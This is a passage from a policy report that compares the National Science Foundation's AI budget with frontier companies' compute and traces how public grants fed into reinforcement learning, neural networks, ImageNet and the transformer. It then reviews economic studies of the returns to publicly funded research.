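| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because both companies also use their chips for other purposes, such as running cloud services and choosing what users see in their feeds.

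NSF's budget can be compared with the companies' compute by estimating how many chips it could rent. Denain and Wu assumed that a chip similar to the H100 rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, or about $13,000 to $26,000 a year. If NSF had spent its whole $965 million on such chips, leaving nothing to pay researchers, it could have rented 37,000 to 73,000 of them for a year. That is 2 to 4 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and about 1 percent of the five companies' combined compute.

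The companies use part of their compute to serve customers, which a research funder does not need to do. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Tom's Hardware estimated that at least 66 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Counting only research compute would therefore at most roughly double NSF's hypothetical share.

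OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 alone. Over the long run, a dollar has bought about 30 percent more AI computing power each year, so a funder with a flat budget can buy more each year but still falls further behind. In 2026 it may not be able to buy more, because rental prices have risen by about 30 percent.

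Epoch AI doubts that the leading companies can keep growing this fast. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the supply of chips, partly by taking a larger share of the world's compute, and within a few years there may be little left to take. Their growth would then depend on how fast the world can build new capacity. The gap between companies and universities would still be enormous, but it might widen more slowly.

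### Public computing for researchers

Few university groups could buy enough compute for large experiments with an ordinary grant. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main federal attempt to help them. NSF and other agencies began its pilot in January 2024. Federal agencies contribute time on supercomputers, while companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic contribute cloud computing, software or access to their models. Nvidia pledged $30 million in support and Microsoft $20 million in computing credits. Researchers apply with a short proposal and, if successful, receive computing time or other resources instead of cash.

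A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full version of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) would cost $2.6 billion over six years. In 2025 NSF invited proposals for a centre to run the NAIRR permanently, but still lists the resource as a pilot on its website. Because much of the capacity comes from donors, researchers depend partly on the companies whose systems some of them study. A donor can also withdraw more easily than a supplier under contract.

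NSF plans to create regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, in which state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies will partner to give researchers, students and teachers access to compute and data. At Denain and Wu's prices, the hubs could rent 3,800 to 7,600 chips for one year if they spent the programme's entire $100 million on them.

Company data centres are about a hundred times larger. Project Rainier, an Amazon campus in Indiana that Anthropic uses, had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI's two Colossus data centres in Memphis together had about 550,000, and the company planned to expand the second to around 1.4 million. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI under a contract that will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered, which the companies expected in December 2026. At that rate, the budget for the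 regional hubs would cover one day of Anthropic's rent, and NSF's annual AI funding would cover nine days.

NSF does not expect to close this gap. Ellen Zegura, the acting head of its computing directorate, said NSF will be "priced out of" the very highest-end capabilities, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. The agency instead aims to give many researchers access one level down, where she sees more opportunity for new or disruptive ideas. But she said researchers must stay "in shooting distance" of the top, because otherwise they have no path from testing an idea to trying it at full scale.

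Smaller companies' spending suggests how much that level costs. In the year Denain and Wu studied, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute and Z.ai spent $216 million. Both released their own models, and NSF's annual AI total is more than twice their combined spending. Such companies can save money by learning from the leaders which methods work, but three companies are too few to estimate how much. A public funder could probably afford one developer of this size, but only by taking hundreds of millions of dollars from other projects.

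NSF's largest step in this direction is a project with Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, to build open AI models for science. The institute plans to release the models with their training data and code, so that scientists can examine how a model learned and change it for their own work. Under the agreement, announced in August 2025, NSF provides $75 million and Nvidia $77 million over five years, or about $30 million a year in total. That is roughly a fifth of MiniMax's annual spending on research compute, so the project can support useful models for scientists but is unlikely to produce one that rivals the best commercial systems.

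For the Genesis Mission, NSF committed $400 million over four years to 20 automated laboratories, or about $5 million a year for each, along with over $80 million for data infrastructure and up to $100 million for scientific datasets. This money has more effect than it would if spent competing for chips, since an AI company with plenty of compute may still lack good measurements of new materials or living cells. In October 2026 President Trump announced that a group of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon had also committed over $2.4 billion to Genesis, Mother Jones reported. That is two and a half times NSF's annual AI total, though the companies may provide the money over several years.

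### Models, papers and people

Industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent in 2023, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. Universities produced about 85 percent of AI publications in 2023. Neither share measures a sector's contribution very well, because model counts don't reflect who invented the methods the models use, and publication counts omit research that companies keep secret.

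Most new AI PhDs also go to companies. The 2024 AI Index reports that about 71 percent of people who completed AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2022 took jobs in industry, while 20 percent stayed in universities. In 2011, each share was about 41 percent.

Universities still train these people, and training is where public money compares best with private money. If AI's share of NSF's 40,200 graduate students in FY2025 matches its 11 percent share of the budget, about 4,400 of them worked on AI. That is nearly as many as the 5,300 or so employees, including sales and administrative staff, that Anthropic had in September 2026 according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and NSF supports them at a small fraction of the cost.

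AI companies, like universities, do exploratory research. About 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. But companies choose experiments that might improve their own models, and they can keep the results private. Academics build their careers on publishing, usually in enough detail for others to check and reuse the work.

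University researchers can also spend years on an approach that no company is selling. Zegura said that NSF had moved the staff who run its AI institutes closer to those who run its computing programmes, which could make it easier to experiment with alternative basic designs for AI systems. Most of these designs will probably fail, and a company hurrying to release its next model has little reason to pay for them.

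Academics can test a company's claims about its products without a financial stake in the result, although some receive company money or free computing. Much of this work is cheap. For example, a team needs only access to the model and careful graders to measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice. Testing whether a new training method makes a large model more honest costs far more, because researchers have to train large models, and only a few companies can afford to do that at the frontier.

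## Tracing past grants to present AI systems

NSF's AI budget is now a few percent of what the largest companies spend on research, but NSF made many of its older grants when companies spent little on AI. NSF says its early investments laid the technical foundations of today's systems. The University of Chicago's *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America’s AI superiority*, by two of its computing and statistics professors, makes the stronger claim that ChatGPT and similar systems "sprouted from NSF-funded fundamental university research". Grant records make it possible to check how accurate these claims are.

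### Four routes from a grant to a product

The most familiar route from a grant to an AI system is a published paper describing a method that engineers at a company then use. Authors normally thank their funders at the end of a paper and often give the award number, which anyone can look up in NSF's public database. One can then follow citations forward to later papers, or start with a product and work back. But an acknowledgement does not show how much of the work a grant paid for, and researchers may cite a paper as a courtesy even if their work did not depend on it. The large publication indexes started to record acknowledgements systematically only in 2008, so for older work someone has to read the papers.

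Patents are a second way to trace ideas. Applicants list relevant earlier patents and papers, and since 1980 US law has required universities to declare federal funding in the patents that result from it. *The Direction of Technical Change in AI* covers every AI patent filed in the United States and measures each one's influence through all the possible chains of later inventions, which a simple citation count would miss. But a company can use a published algorithm without a patent, and several of the most important ideas in AI would barely show up in a patent search.

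Grants also pay to train researchers. Many industry research managers regard educated students as the most valuable result of university research, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999). American universities awarded 19 doctorates in computer science in 1966 and over 900 in 1995, and federal agencies paid for roughly 70 percent of university research in the subject from 1973 onwards. Tracing grants through the people they supported means comparing CVs and dissertations with company staff lists, which is slow but finds support that papers leave out. Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project described below, held an NSF graduate fellowship from 1999 to 2002 that the paper introducing ImageNet does not mention.

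Companies can also use data and software that grants helped to create. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of known structures that scientists had filled over decades. This route is fairly easy to trace because developers usually name, or at least used to name, the datasets they train on.

The last route is computing. The Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic, owed much to a computer paid for by the Air Force. From 1981 to 1995, the federal government supplied between 59 and 76 percent of spending on research equipment in university computer science. Computing centres keep records of who used their machines, but one machine may serve hundreds of projects, and it is hard to say which would have failed without it.

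### The early decades

AI research began with private money. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, starts with two papers on chess-playing machines that Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories wrote in 1950. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched the field, and companies paid their own researchers to attend. IBM was an early supporter but became less interested, and around 1960 an internal report argued against broad support for AI.

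The military took over as the main funder of AI research. The Air Force paid for most of the work on the Logic Theorist, and from 1962 DARPA funding turned a handful of small projects into a large field. DARPA provided most of the country's support for AI until the 1990s.

NSF helped lay the foundations of AI, but the Defense Department paid for more of them in the mid to late 1980s. In 1984, federal agencies spent $44.1 million on basic AI research, of which civilian agencies contributed $12 million, or 27 percent. By 1988, the civilian share had risen to 41 percent of $86 million. NSF was only one of the civilian agencies, so its own share was lower.

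Speech recognition is the best-documented case from this period. In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand continuous speech. James and Janet Baker, two doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon University, used statistics, such as how likely one word is to follow another, instead of the rules of English. Their approach soon outperformed its rivals. It reached the market mainly because the Bakers took it with them, first to IBM in 1975, then to a subsidiary of Exxon, and then to Dragon Systems, which they founded in 1982. Dragon released a general dictation program for continuous speech in 1997.

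DARPA gave up on the programme after the first five years because some of its managers thought it had failed. IBM and other companies kept working on the problem until DARPA returned to it on a large scale in 1984.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. Companies use the technique to train chatbots, robots and game-playing programs. Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traced the idea to a 1948 report by Alan Turing, and several researchers built simple versions in the 1950s. Most of the field then neglected it. Barto says this was because researchers confused it with learning from labelled examples, where the system is told the right answer and corrects its errors.

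A. Harry Klopf, an Air Force scientist, helped revive it. He theorized that individual brain cells seek something like pleasure, and he secured Air Force money for a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to find out whether the idea was worth pursuing. The project hired Barto as a postdoctoral researcher in the late 1970s, and Richard Sutton joined as a graduate student.

By 1983 Barto, Sutton and another student, Charles Anderson, had developed what they called the actor-critic architecture. One part of the program, the actor, chooses actions, and the other, the critic, learns to predict how much reward is still to come. The critic is useful because the reward often arrives late. A chess program is rewarded for winning only at the end of the game, but if the predicted reward drops sharply after a move, the program can learn at once that the move was probably bad.

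The Air Force paid for the early years of Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton's work on reinforcement learning. NSF's support came mostly later and covered many of the following years. NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award* lists six programmes that supported Barto, without dates or amounts. One of them, the National Robotics Initiative, began only in 2011, so some of this support came long after the founding papers. Sutton published the fullest early account of the prediction method in 1988, while he worked for the telephone company GTE. He later moved to Canada, where the province of Alberta and the national research council funded him. Barto said in Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025) that there were periods when he could not get any funding.

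In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM used the method to train a backgammon program that played at close to the level of the best humans. DeepMind followed with Go programs in 2016 and 2017. David Silver, who led that work, had done his doctorate with Sutton in Alberta. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in 2022, with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer.

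### Neural networks

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, and training adjusts the strength of each connection. The physicist John Hopfield showed in a 1982 paper how such a network could store patterns and recover them from incomplete versions. NSF supported that paper and some of Geoffrey Hinton's work in the 1980s. Several of the awards NSF lists for the two men were for physics, including a series on the physics of biological molecules, so a search limited to AI grants would miss them. But Hinton's award, for search methods in "massively parallel networks", came from an AI programme, according to COSSA's *NSF Researchers Awarded Physics Nobel Prize*. The same programme also funded Barto.

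Backpropagation, the method used to train nearly all of today's neural networks, had funders other than the NSF. It works backwards from the error in a network's output to calculate how much each connection contributed, then adjusts each one slightly. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in a 1986 paper, in which they thanked the US Office of Naval Research and a private foundation for financial support.

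Hinton moved to Canada at about that time, and Canadian funders supported him for the rest of his academic career. NSERC, Canada's science and engineering research council, gave him his first grant for neural networks in 1986 and kept funding him until 2017. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) made him a fellow of its first programme in 1987 and, according to CIFAR (2024), also gave him financial support. He directed its programme on neural computation from 2004 to 2013, according to CIFAR's *Geoffrey Hinton*.

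Companies adopted neural networks twice. In the 1990s, banks used a system from Bell Laboratories that read handwritten amounts on cheques. Progress then stalled, and by 2008 many researchers had moved on to other methods, as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts. In 2012, Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network called AlexNet in an image-recognition contest and made about 41 percent fewer errors than the runner-up. Google bought their startup the next year, and Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI. The Canadian funders have a much better claim to credit for this second adoption than NSF does.

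### ImageNet

AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's team built at Princeton and then Stanford. When Li began in early 2007, most of her colleagues were trying to improve algorithms, and few saw the point of a much larger dataset. Li took her categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning (Schwarz, 2025, *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*). Princeton researchers started WordNet in 1985, at first with money from the Office of Naval Research.

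NSF's *Decoding the Visual World* links the launch of ImageNet in 2009 to Li's CAREER award, an NSF grant for junior faculty. Li's CV (Li, 2011) lists the $548,795 award as starting in July 2009, but her team had already presented ImageNet in June, with 3.2 million images labelled. It may have helped the team expand the collection to over 14 million images and start the annual contest that AlexNet won, though the grant's stated subject was recognising events and interpreting whole images, not building a dataset.

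By Fei-Fei Li's account, ImageNet won none of the federal grants she applied for. NSF money still reached the project through Kai Li, a Princeton expert on computer systems who supported the idea when few others did. He had an NSF grant and research grants from Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo. Fei-Fei Li had grants from Google and Microsoft. The team first planned to pay undergraduates to find the images, but calculated that this would take 90 years. It finished the first version in two and a half years by using Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. ImageNet's acknowledged sponsors are Google, Nvidia, NSF, the Amazon subsidiary A9 and the two universities.

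NSF paid for part of Li's training and some of her later work, as well as some of a colleague's research. This contribution was real, but smaller than the agency's account suggests. Companies quickly adopted the dataset, partly because it was free for researchers to use and gave them a common test. By 2014 all the leading entries in the contest used deep neural networks, and Google had hired two of that year's winners.

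### The transformer

The transformer, the basic design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models, came from a company. Eight researchers, nearly all of them at Google, introduced it in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier language systems mostly read a text one word at a time. A transformer processes all the words of a passage together and calculates, for each word, how much weight to give every other word. This calculation, called attention, allows the system to connect a pronoun with a name many sentences earlier. Because it can run in parallel on many chips, companies can train transformers on enormous amounts of text.

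Google paid the researchers and provided the chips, and the paper acknowledges no outside funding. The work it builds on had more varied support.

| What the transformer paper used | Where it came from | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, in an earlier form (2014) | University of Montreal and a German university | NSERC, CIFAR and Canadian public computing centres, among others |
| Layer normalization, which keeps signals in the network at a steady scale (2016) | University of Toronto | NSERC, a Canadian infrastructure fund and Google |
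| Dropout, which switches off random units in training so that the network does not rely on a few (2014) | University of Toronto | NSERC and the province of Ontario |
| Residual connections, which carry signals past some layers unchanged (2015) | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Text for the translation tests | Partly European Parliament proceedings | European Union, for the proceedings and their translation |
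| Text for the grammar tests (1993) | University of Pennsylvania | Mainly US defence agencies |

Five of these six ingredients received public money, but NSF was not the main funder of any. The sixth, residual connections, benefited indirectly from public funding because Microsoft's researchers developed them by testing them on ImageNet. The table covers only the main components and test data. Many of the other recent papers the Google team cited came from company laboratories, so a full count would give industry a larger share.

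Universities also trained the inventors. Ashish Vaswani, the first author, had a doctorate from the University of Southern California, and Łukasz Kaiser had worked for France's national research agency. The Chicago professors' claim therefore needs correcting, because although generative AI grew partly from publicly funded university research, much of the money came from Canada, Europe and the US military rather than from NSF.

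### How long it took

The time from a grant to a product depends heavily on where one starts counting and what one accepts as commercial use.

| Case | Start | Company use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | DARPA programme, 1971 | Dragon's dictation program, 1997 | 26 |
| Reinforcement learning | Air Force project, about 1979 | IBM's backgammon research, 1992 | 13 |
| Reinforcement learning | Air Force project, about 1979 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 43 |
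| Neural networks | Hopfield's paper, 1982 | Google buys Hinton's startup, 2013 | 31 |
| ImageNet | Work begins, 2007 | Google buys Hinton's startup, 2013 | 6 |
| Transformer | Google's paper, 2017 | Google uses it in web search, 2019 | 2 |

Ideas generally took decades to come into use, while ImageNet took six years and the transformer two. Google could use the transformer at once because it had invented it, whereas a company uses a university's idea only after someone there notices it and has a use for it. Datasets tend to spread faster than ideas because others can use them as they are.

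A long delay doesn't necessarily mean the research was slow to succeed. As the National Research Council pointed out, some results become useful only after another technology has advanced. Neural networks worked much better once researchers had large datasets and fast graphics chips, which hardly existed in the 1980s.

### Whether the ideas would have come anyway

These records show that public money contributed, but they don't show that the same ideas would have arrived much later without it. Michael Littman, who heads the NSF division that funds much of its AI research, said that many of today's AI breakthroughs "wouldn't be possible" without Barto's work. He may be right, but acknowledgements and citations can't confirm it.

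Tracing usually starts with a success and works backwards, so it suffers from survivorship bias and misses the grants that led nowhere. In 1983 DARPA announced a ten-year, $1 billion programme called Strategic Computing. Its contractors struggled to meet their targets, and the companies that built specialised AI computers following its launch soon collapsed. NSF has spent more than $1 billion on image-related research since the late 1960s, and its histories focus on the part that led to face recognition and medical scans. Measuring what a typical grant achieves would require following all the grants from a given year forward, as some statistical studies attempt. Failed projects can also teach researchers something useful, so their value should not be counted as zero.

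Shared credit makes the effect of a grant even harder to measure. NSF, NSERC and CIFAR all claim credit for Hinton's work, and if each counted its full value, the total would be three times the true value. It is more useful to ask what would have happened without one of the funders. ImageNet is an unusually good test case because Li built it without getting the federal grants she wanted. Some NSF money did reach the project, but ImageNet would probably have appeared without it, though perhaps later or smaller, because companies were already supporting the work and an Amazon service made the labelling affordable.

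Several people also tend to have the same idea at about the same time. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published the calculation behind backpropagation in 1970, and Paul Werbos described its use for training networks well before the famous 1986 paper. David Parker and Yann LeCun each developed their own versions around 1985. Removing any one funder would probably have delayed backpropagation by a few years at most. The revival of neural networks could also have come through speech recognition, where researchers were getting promising results shortly before AlexNet.

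Reinforcement learning is more likely to have faced a long delay without federal funding. Turing proposed the idea in 1948, but it made little progress after early experiments until Barto and Sutton took it up around 1980, according to ACM, the computing society that gives the Turing Award. Few others were working on the problem, though Werbos proposed a related method in 1977. If the Air Force had turned Klopf down, the field might have waited another decade. This is a guess, and the credit would go more to the Air Force than to NSF.

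Supporters of public funding answer these doubts well by pointing out that companies had often abandoned the subject. IBM and AT&T both cut back their AI research when it became clear that fundamental work might not pay off for more than a decade, while federal agencies continued to invest. A company that has closed its programme is unlikely to make the same discovery a year later, so public money in such a field does more than replace private money. Neural network research before 2012 is a good example. NSERC and CIFAR kept a small group of experts together while most researchers had lost interest, and those experts were ready when the necessary data and chips became available.

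The reply is weaker as a defence of any particular agency, because public funders also follow fashion. DARPA dropped speech recognition while IBM persisted, Barto had periods without funding, and reviewers rejected ImageNet. The reply also applies to fewer subjects than it once did. Companies now spend billions of dollars on neural networks and reinforcement learning, so a new grant in either area is much harder to justify as support for an abandoned idea.

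## Measuring what public research money adds

Economists avoid the survivorship bias of success stories by following thousands of grants, or whole agency budgets, and comparing outcomes where public money rose with outcomes where it did not. Most of their evidence comes from medicine, energy and defence.

Economists want to know how companies respond to public research money. Public money crowds out private money if it leads companies to do less research of their own, and crowds it in if it leads them to do more. Economists also measure spillovers, the benefits of research that go to people who did not pay for it.

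### Why a simple correlation misleads

Fields that receive more public money tend to produce more inventions, but funders also choose fields that already look promising. After the cancer drug Gleevec succeeded, for example, both governments and drug companies had reason to put more money into research on the cell signalling behind it. Anyone who compared public funding with later patents would credit the grants with inventions that Gleevec had inspired. The same mistake is easy to make in AI. NSF's AI funding rose by half in FY2025 while company spending rose sharply, but the two increases don't show that NSF caused the boom.

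Congress sometimes raises research budgets to stimulate a weak economy, so the extra money coincides with slow growth and looks less useful than it was. Grants to individual scientists can look more useful than they were, because the best scientists win more grants but would probably have achieved more than their colleagues without them.

Economists look for funding changes unrelated to a field's prospects. A proposal may miss an award by one place in a ranking, or an agency may lose money because of an unrelated budget dispute. Both cases come close to an experiment, but they measure slightly different things. Comparing proposals just above and just below the cutoff shows what the last few grants added, while a change in an agency's whole budget also affects how many people enter the field.

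### Grants just above and below the cutoff

NIH, which funds medical research, is well suited to this kind of study. Reviewers score each application, and each institute generally funds them in order of rank until its money runs out. Applications just above the cutoff are hardly better than those just below it. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) sorted NIH grants into 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific approach and year. By luck, some combinations received more than their share of the borderline awards, and the study used this extra money to estimate how funding changed patenting by drug and biotechnology companies up to 2012.

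An extra $10 million produced 2.7 more company patents, or roughly one for every two or three grants. The standard error was 1.4, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 5.3. A second method, which followed funding within each research area over time, gave 3.2 patents with a much smaller margin of error, but it is more prone to bias from promising fields attracting money. A positive effect is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

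Azoulay and colleagues tested whether NIH grants crowded out company research by counting all company patents in related areas, including those that did not cite NIH-funded work. The total rose, which it would not have done if grants had simply replaced company research. Companies could still have patented more while spending less on research, for instance by hiring scientists whom NIH grants had trained.

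More than half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. The official subject of a grant is therefore a poor guide to where its results will be used, which matters when a funder labels a grant as AI safety research. Few of the patents led to a medicine, and even after twenty years, fewer than 5 percent of NIH grants had produced research cited in a patent for an approved drug.

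Sabrina Howell used a similar cutoff to study grants to small energy companies. The Department of Energy ranks applicants for its Small Business Innovation Research awards, so she could compare narrow winners with narrow losers. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), she found that an early award of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital and increased its patents and revenue. In a 2014 draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, the chance of raising venture capital rose from 10 to 19 percent. The effects were stronger for companies short of money.

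The follow-on awards of $1 million did much less. They slightly increased patents, weighted by citations, and had no other measurable effect. Nearly 40 percent of the early winners never applied for a follow-on award, and many of these had already raised venture capital, as Howell explained in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. So the larger awards went disproportionately to companies that investors had not funded.

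Howell and three colleagues also compared two kinds of Air Force competition. In one, officials specified the technology they wanted, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. In the other, companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Winning an open competition increased patents, investment and military use of the product, while winning a competition for a specified technology had no measurable effect. This is mild evidence in favour of NSF's investigator-driven calls over its directed ones, although companies selling to the military are very different from university laboratories.

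Studies that follow only grant winners miss most of the spillovers. Some US states add their own money to a federal energy grant, so similar companies receive different amounts. In *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, Myers and Lanahan (2022) used these differences to estimate that for every patent by a grant recipient, others produced three more. About 40 percent of the spillovers went abroad. If AI research has similar spillovers, US grants also speed up foreign AI developers, and cutting the grants would slow those developers down.

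### Agency budgets and the wider economy

A cutoff study covers one programme. To estimate the effect of federal research as a whole, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, collected the appropriations of five agencies, including NSF, from 1947 to 2019. They found 257 large changes and read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to learn the reason for each. They set aside the 46 made in response to recessions, inflation or energy shocks. The rest were made for longer-term reasons, such as putting a man on the moon or reducing deaths from cancer.

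They then tracked total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. For several years after an increase in civilian research money, productivity barely changed. It then rose slowly, and the effect became clear after 8 to 15 years. An increase large enough to raise the government's accumulated research capital by 1 percent eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2 percent.

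*The Returns to Government R&D*, by Fieldhouse and Mertens, calculates an annual return of 140 to 210 percent, meaning that an extra dollar of civilian research capital adds $1.40 to $2.10 to output each year. The abstract of an earlier version gave 150 to 300 percent. Most of the extra money in their data went to NASA and then to NIH. When they left NASA out, the estimated effect on productivity was about the same size but much less certain. Because NSF accounts for so little of the money, the result is weak evidence about NSF in particular.

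Each federal dollar for civilian research led companies to add at most 20 cents of their own research capital, a small crowding-in effect. Each dollar for defence research raised private research capital by up to 85 cents after about five years, but that capital then fell below its starting point by a similar amount. Fieldhouse and Mertens found no lasting productivity gain from defence research, though their estimates for it are too imprecise to rule one out.

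Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) found stronger crowding in from defence research in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, which studied industries across rich countries and individual companies in France. They used predicted changes in defence research spending, since governments usually raise military budgets because of threats abroad rather than the prospects of a civilian industry. A 10 percent increase in government-funded research led companies to increase their own by 5 to 6 percent. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries. They published a revised version in 2025.

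The two studies may disagree partly because defence and civilian budgets tend to rise together. Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, suggests in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that the estimate by Moretti and colleagues may include some of the effect of civilian research. Clancy also doubts that all the budget changes in the American study were unrelated to scientific promise. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, for instance, led Congress to spend more on space, but it also showed that space technology worked.

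#### Public and private spillovers compared

Dyèvre (2023), in *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*, looked for the same effects in individual companies. He matched patents to companies listed on North American stock exchanges between 1950 and 2020 and used them to identify which federal agencies worked on technologies similar to each company's. A company with patents in aeronautics, for example, should benefit more from a larger NASA budget than a food company. When war, the space race or the 1973 oil shock changed an agency's budget, he could compare companies that worked on similar technologies to the agency with companies that did not.

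A 1 percent increase in a company's exposure to public research raised its productivity by about 0.025 percent after five years. Small companies gained more than large ones. The sample excludes unlisted companies, which employ most American workers, so the average effect across the economy could differ.

To compare public with private research, Dyèvre used the fact that some patent examiners approve many more applications than others, and applicants cannot choose their examiner. A company working near inventors who were assigned lenient examiners therefore has more patents around it, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the inventions. By this measure, spillovers from public research raised productivity two to three times as much as spillovers from private research.

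Dyèvre told Science|Business that the main difference between public and private funding is the state's focus on fundamental research. Governments may not be any better at choosing projects. Fieldhouse suggested in the same article that it may not matter much whether OpenAI or NSF pays for fundamental research. In AI it probably does matter, because a company can keep a fundamental result secret, and a result that nobody else sees has few spillovers.

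### What happens when funding falls

Cutting funding may have a different effect from increasing it, since a laboratory can lose people faster than it can train them. In 2004 DARPA reduced its funding for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, and the government gave rising corporate funding as one reason. People make the same argument about AI today. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) opens with this example and then examines 61 federal programmes in many fields whose funding fell suddenly by at least 40 percent and later recovered.

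One study followed about 18,000 people who worked on grants at 22 universities between 2001 and 2017. Of these, 1,300 depended mainly on a programme that was cut. They published about 15 percent fewer papers than the others, and the losses were concentrated in basic and highly cited work. Their chance of founding a high-technology company fell by 80 percent of the average, which was only 0.23 percent a year. That difference amounts to about two founders per thousand people a year and rests on few cases.

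By contrast, a researcher's chance of being an inventor on a patent roughly doubled after a federal cut, though the extra patents tended to be less important. Babina and colleagues attribute this to a shift towards company funding. In fields with any private funding, researchers received 29 percent more of it after a federal cut. Companies that pay for university research usually claim rights to the results, whereas federal funders usually leave the researcher free to publish or start a business.

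The increase in private funding is also evidence of crowding out, because companies paid for some work once the government stopped. But they did not replace most of the lost government funding. Private sources had provided only about 13 percent of these researchers' money before the cuts, and total funding still fell by 14 percent. The paper counts are less relevant to AI than the funding figures, because the economists could match researchers only to biomedical publications.

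#### A smaller National Institutes of Health

In 2025 the administration proposed to cut NIH by nearly 40 percent. Azoulay, Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat responded by asking which medicines a cut of that size would have affected in the past. They used old review scores to identify the lowest-ranked 40 percent of grants from 1980 to 2007, then searched for links between those grants and 557 drugs approved from 2000 to 2023. According to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*, 51.4 percent of the drugs had a patent that cited at least one paper funded by those grants.

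This figure mainly shows that lower-ranked grants also produce research that drug developers cite. It is weak evidence of how many drugs would have failed to appear without those grants, because a patent often cites many papers. If a patent cites four NIH-funded papers and each has a 40 percent chance of coming from a grant at risk, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 percent. The proportion in the study is close to that. Patents for 331 drugs, about 59 percent of the total, cited NIH-funded research, and 286 of those drugs had a patent citing research from a grant at risk.

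The economists caution that a citation does not prove a drug depended on the research. The share fell to 11.7 percent under a stricter test, which required at least a quarter of a patent's citations to come from grants at risk. Only 14 drugs had patents that directly acknowledged one of those grants. According to Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025), the study may also understate the damage because it leaves out vaccines, gene therapies, medical devices and scientists who would never have trained.

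Economists at American University projected that federal research cuts only a quarter as large as the administration had threatened would reduce US output by 3.8 percent over the coming years. Harvard Gazette (2025) compared this with the recession of 2008 and 2009. The forecast is separate from another figure in the same article, $2.56 of economic activity for every dollar of biomedical research in 2024. Research findings rarely raise output within a year, so the 2024 figure must mostly count wages and purchases, which many other kinds of public spending would also generate.

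### Where extra money buys less

Even when companies do not cut their research, part of a subsidy can go to higher pay instead of more research, as the economist Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998. Training a scientist takes years, so when the government suddenly spends more, laboratories compete for existing scientists and bid up their salaries. A study that measures only research spending would count those higher salaries as additional research.

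The supply of researchers does grow eventually. In Fieldhouse and Mertens's data, the number of people working in research rose three to eight years after an increase in civilian funding, and the number of new science and engineering doctorates rose later still. Goolsbee's objection therefore applies most strongly to sudden increases and to fields where skilled people are scarce, such as AI. A grant that pays a professor to hire an experienced engineer may mostly take that engineer from another employer. Grants that train students do add people to the field, but only after several years.

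Crowding out also depends on who receives the money. NBER reports that in both the energy and Air Force programmes, awards seemed to displace private investment among larger companies that had already won many of them. Similarly, tax credits for individuals who invest in startups increased the number of such investments by about 18 percent but did not appear to create more high-technology companies or jobs. Many of the investors were insiders or relatives of the founder and would probably have invested anyway.

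Gullo, Page, Weiner and Williams reviewed the literature and found that federal research generally adds to private research rather than replacing it, according to AEI's *Federal R&D Funding Is Even More Valuable Than Washington Thinks* (2025). This more favourable conclusion is compatible with Howell's results, since the average effect across many programmes can be positive while grants to well-funded companies achieve little.

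Additional grants also tend to be worth less than existing ones, because funders try to pick the best proposals first. Clancy, in *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D*, estimates the average benefit of all research, public and private, by dividing growth by what it costs:

benefit per dollar = g / (s × r)

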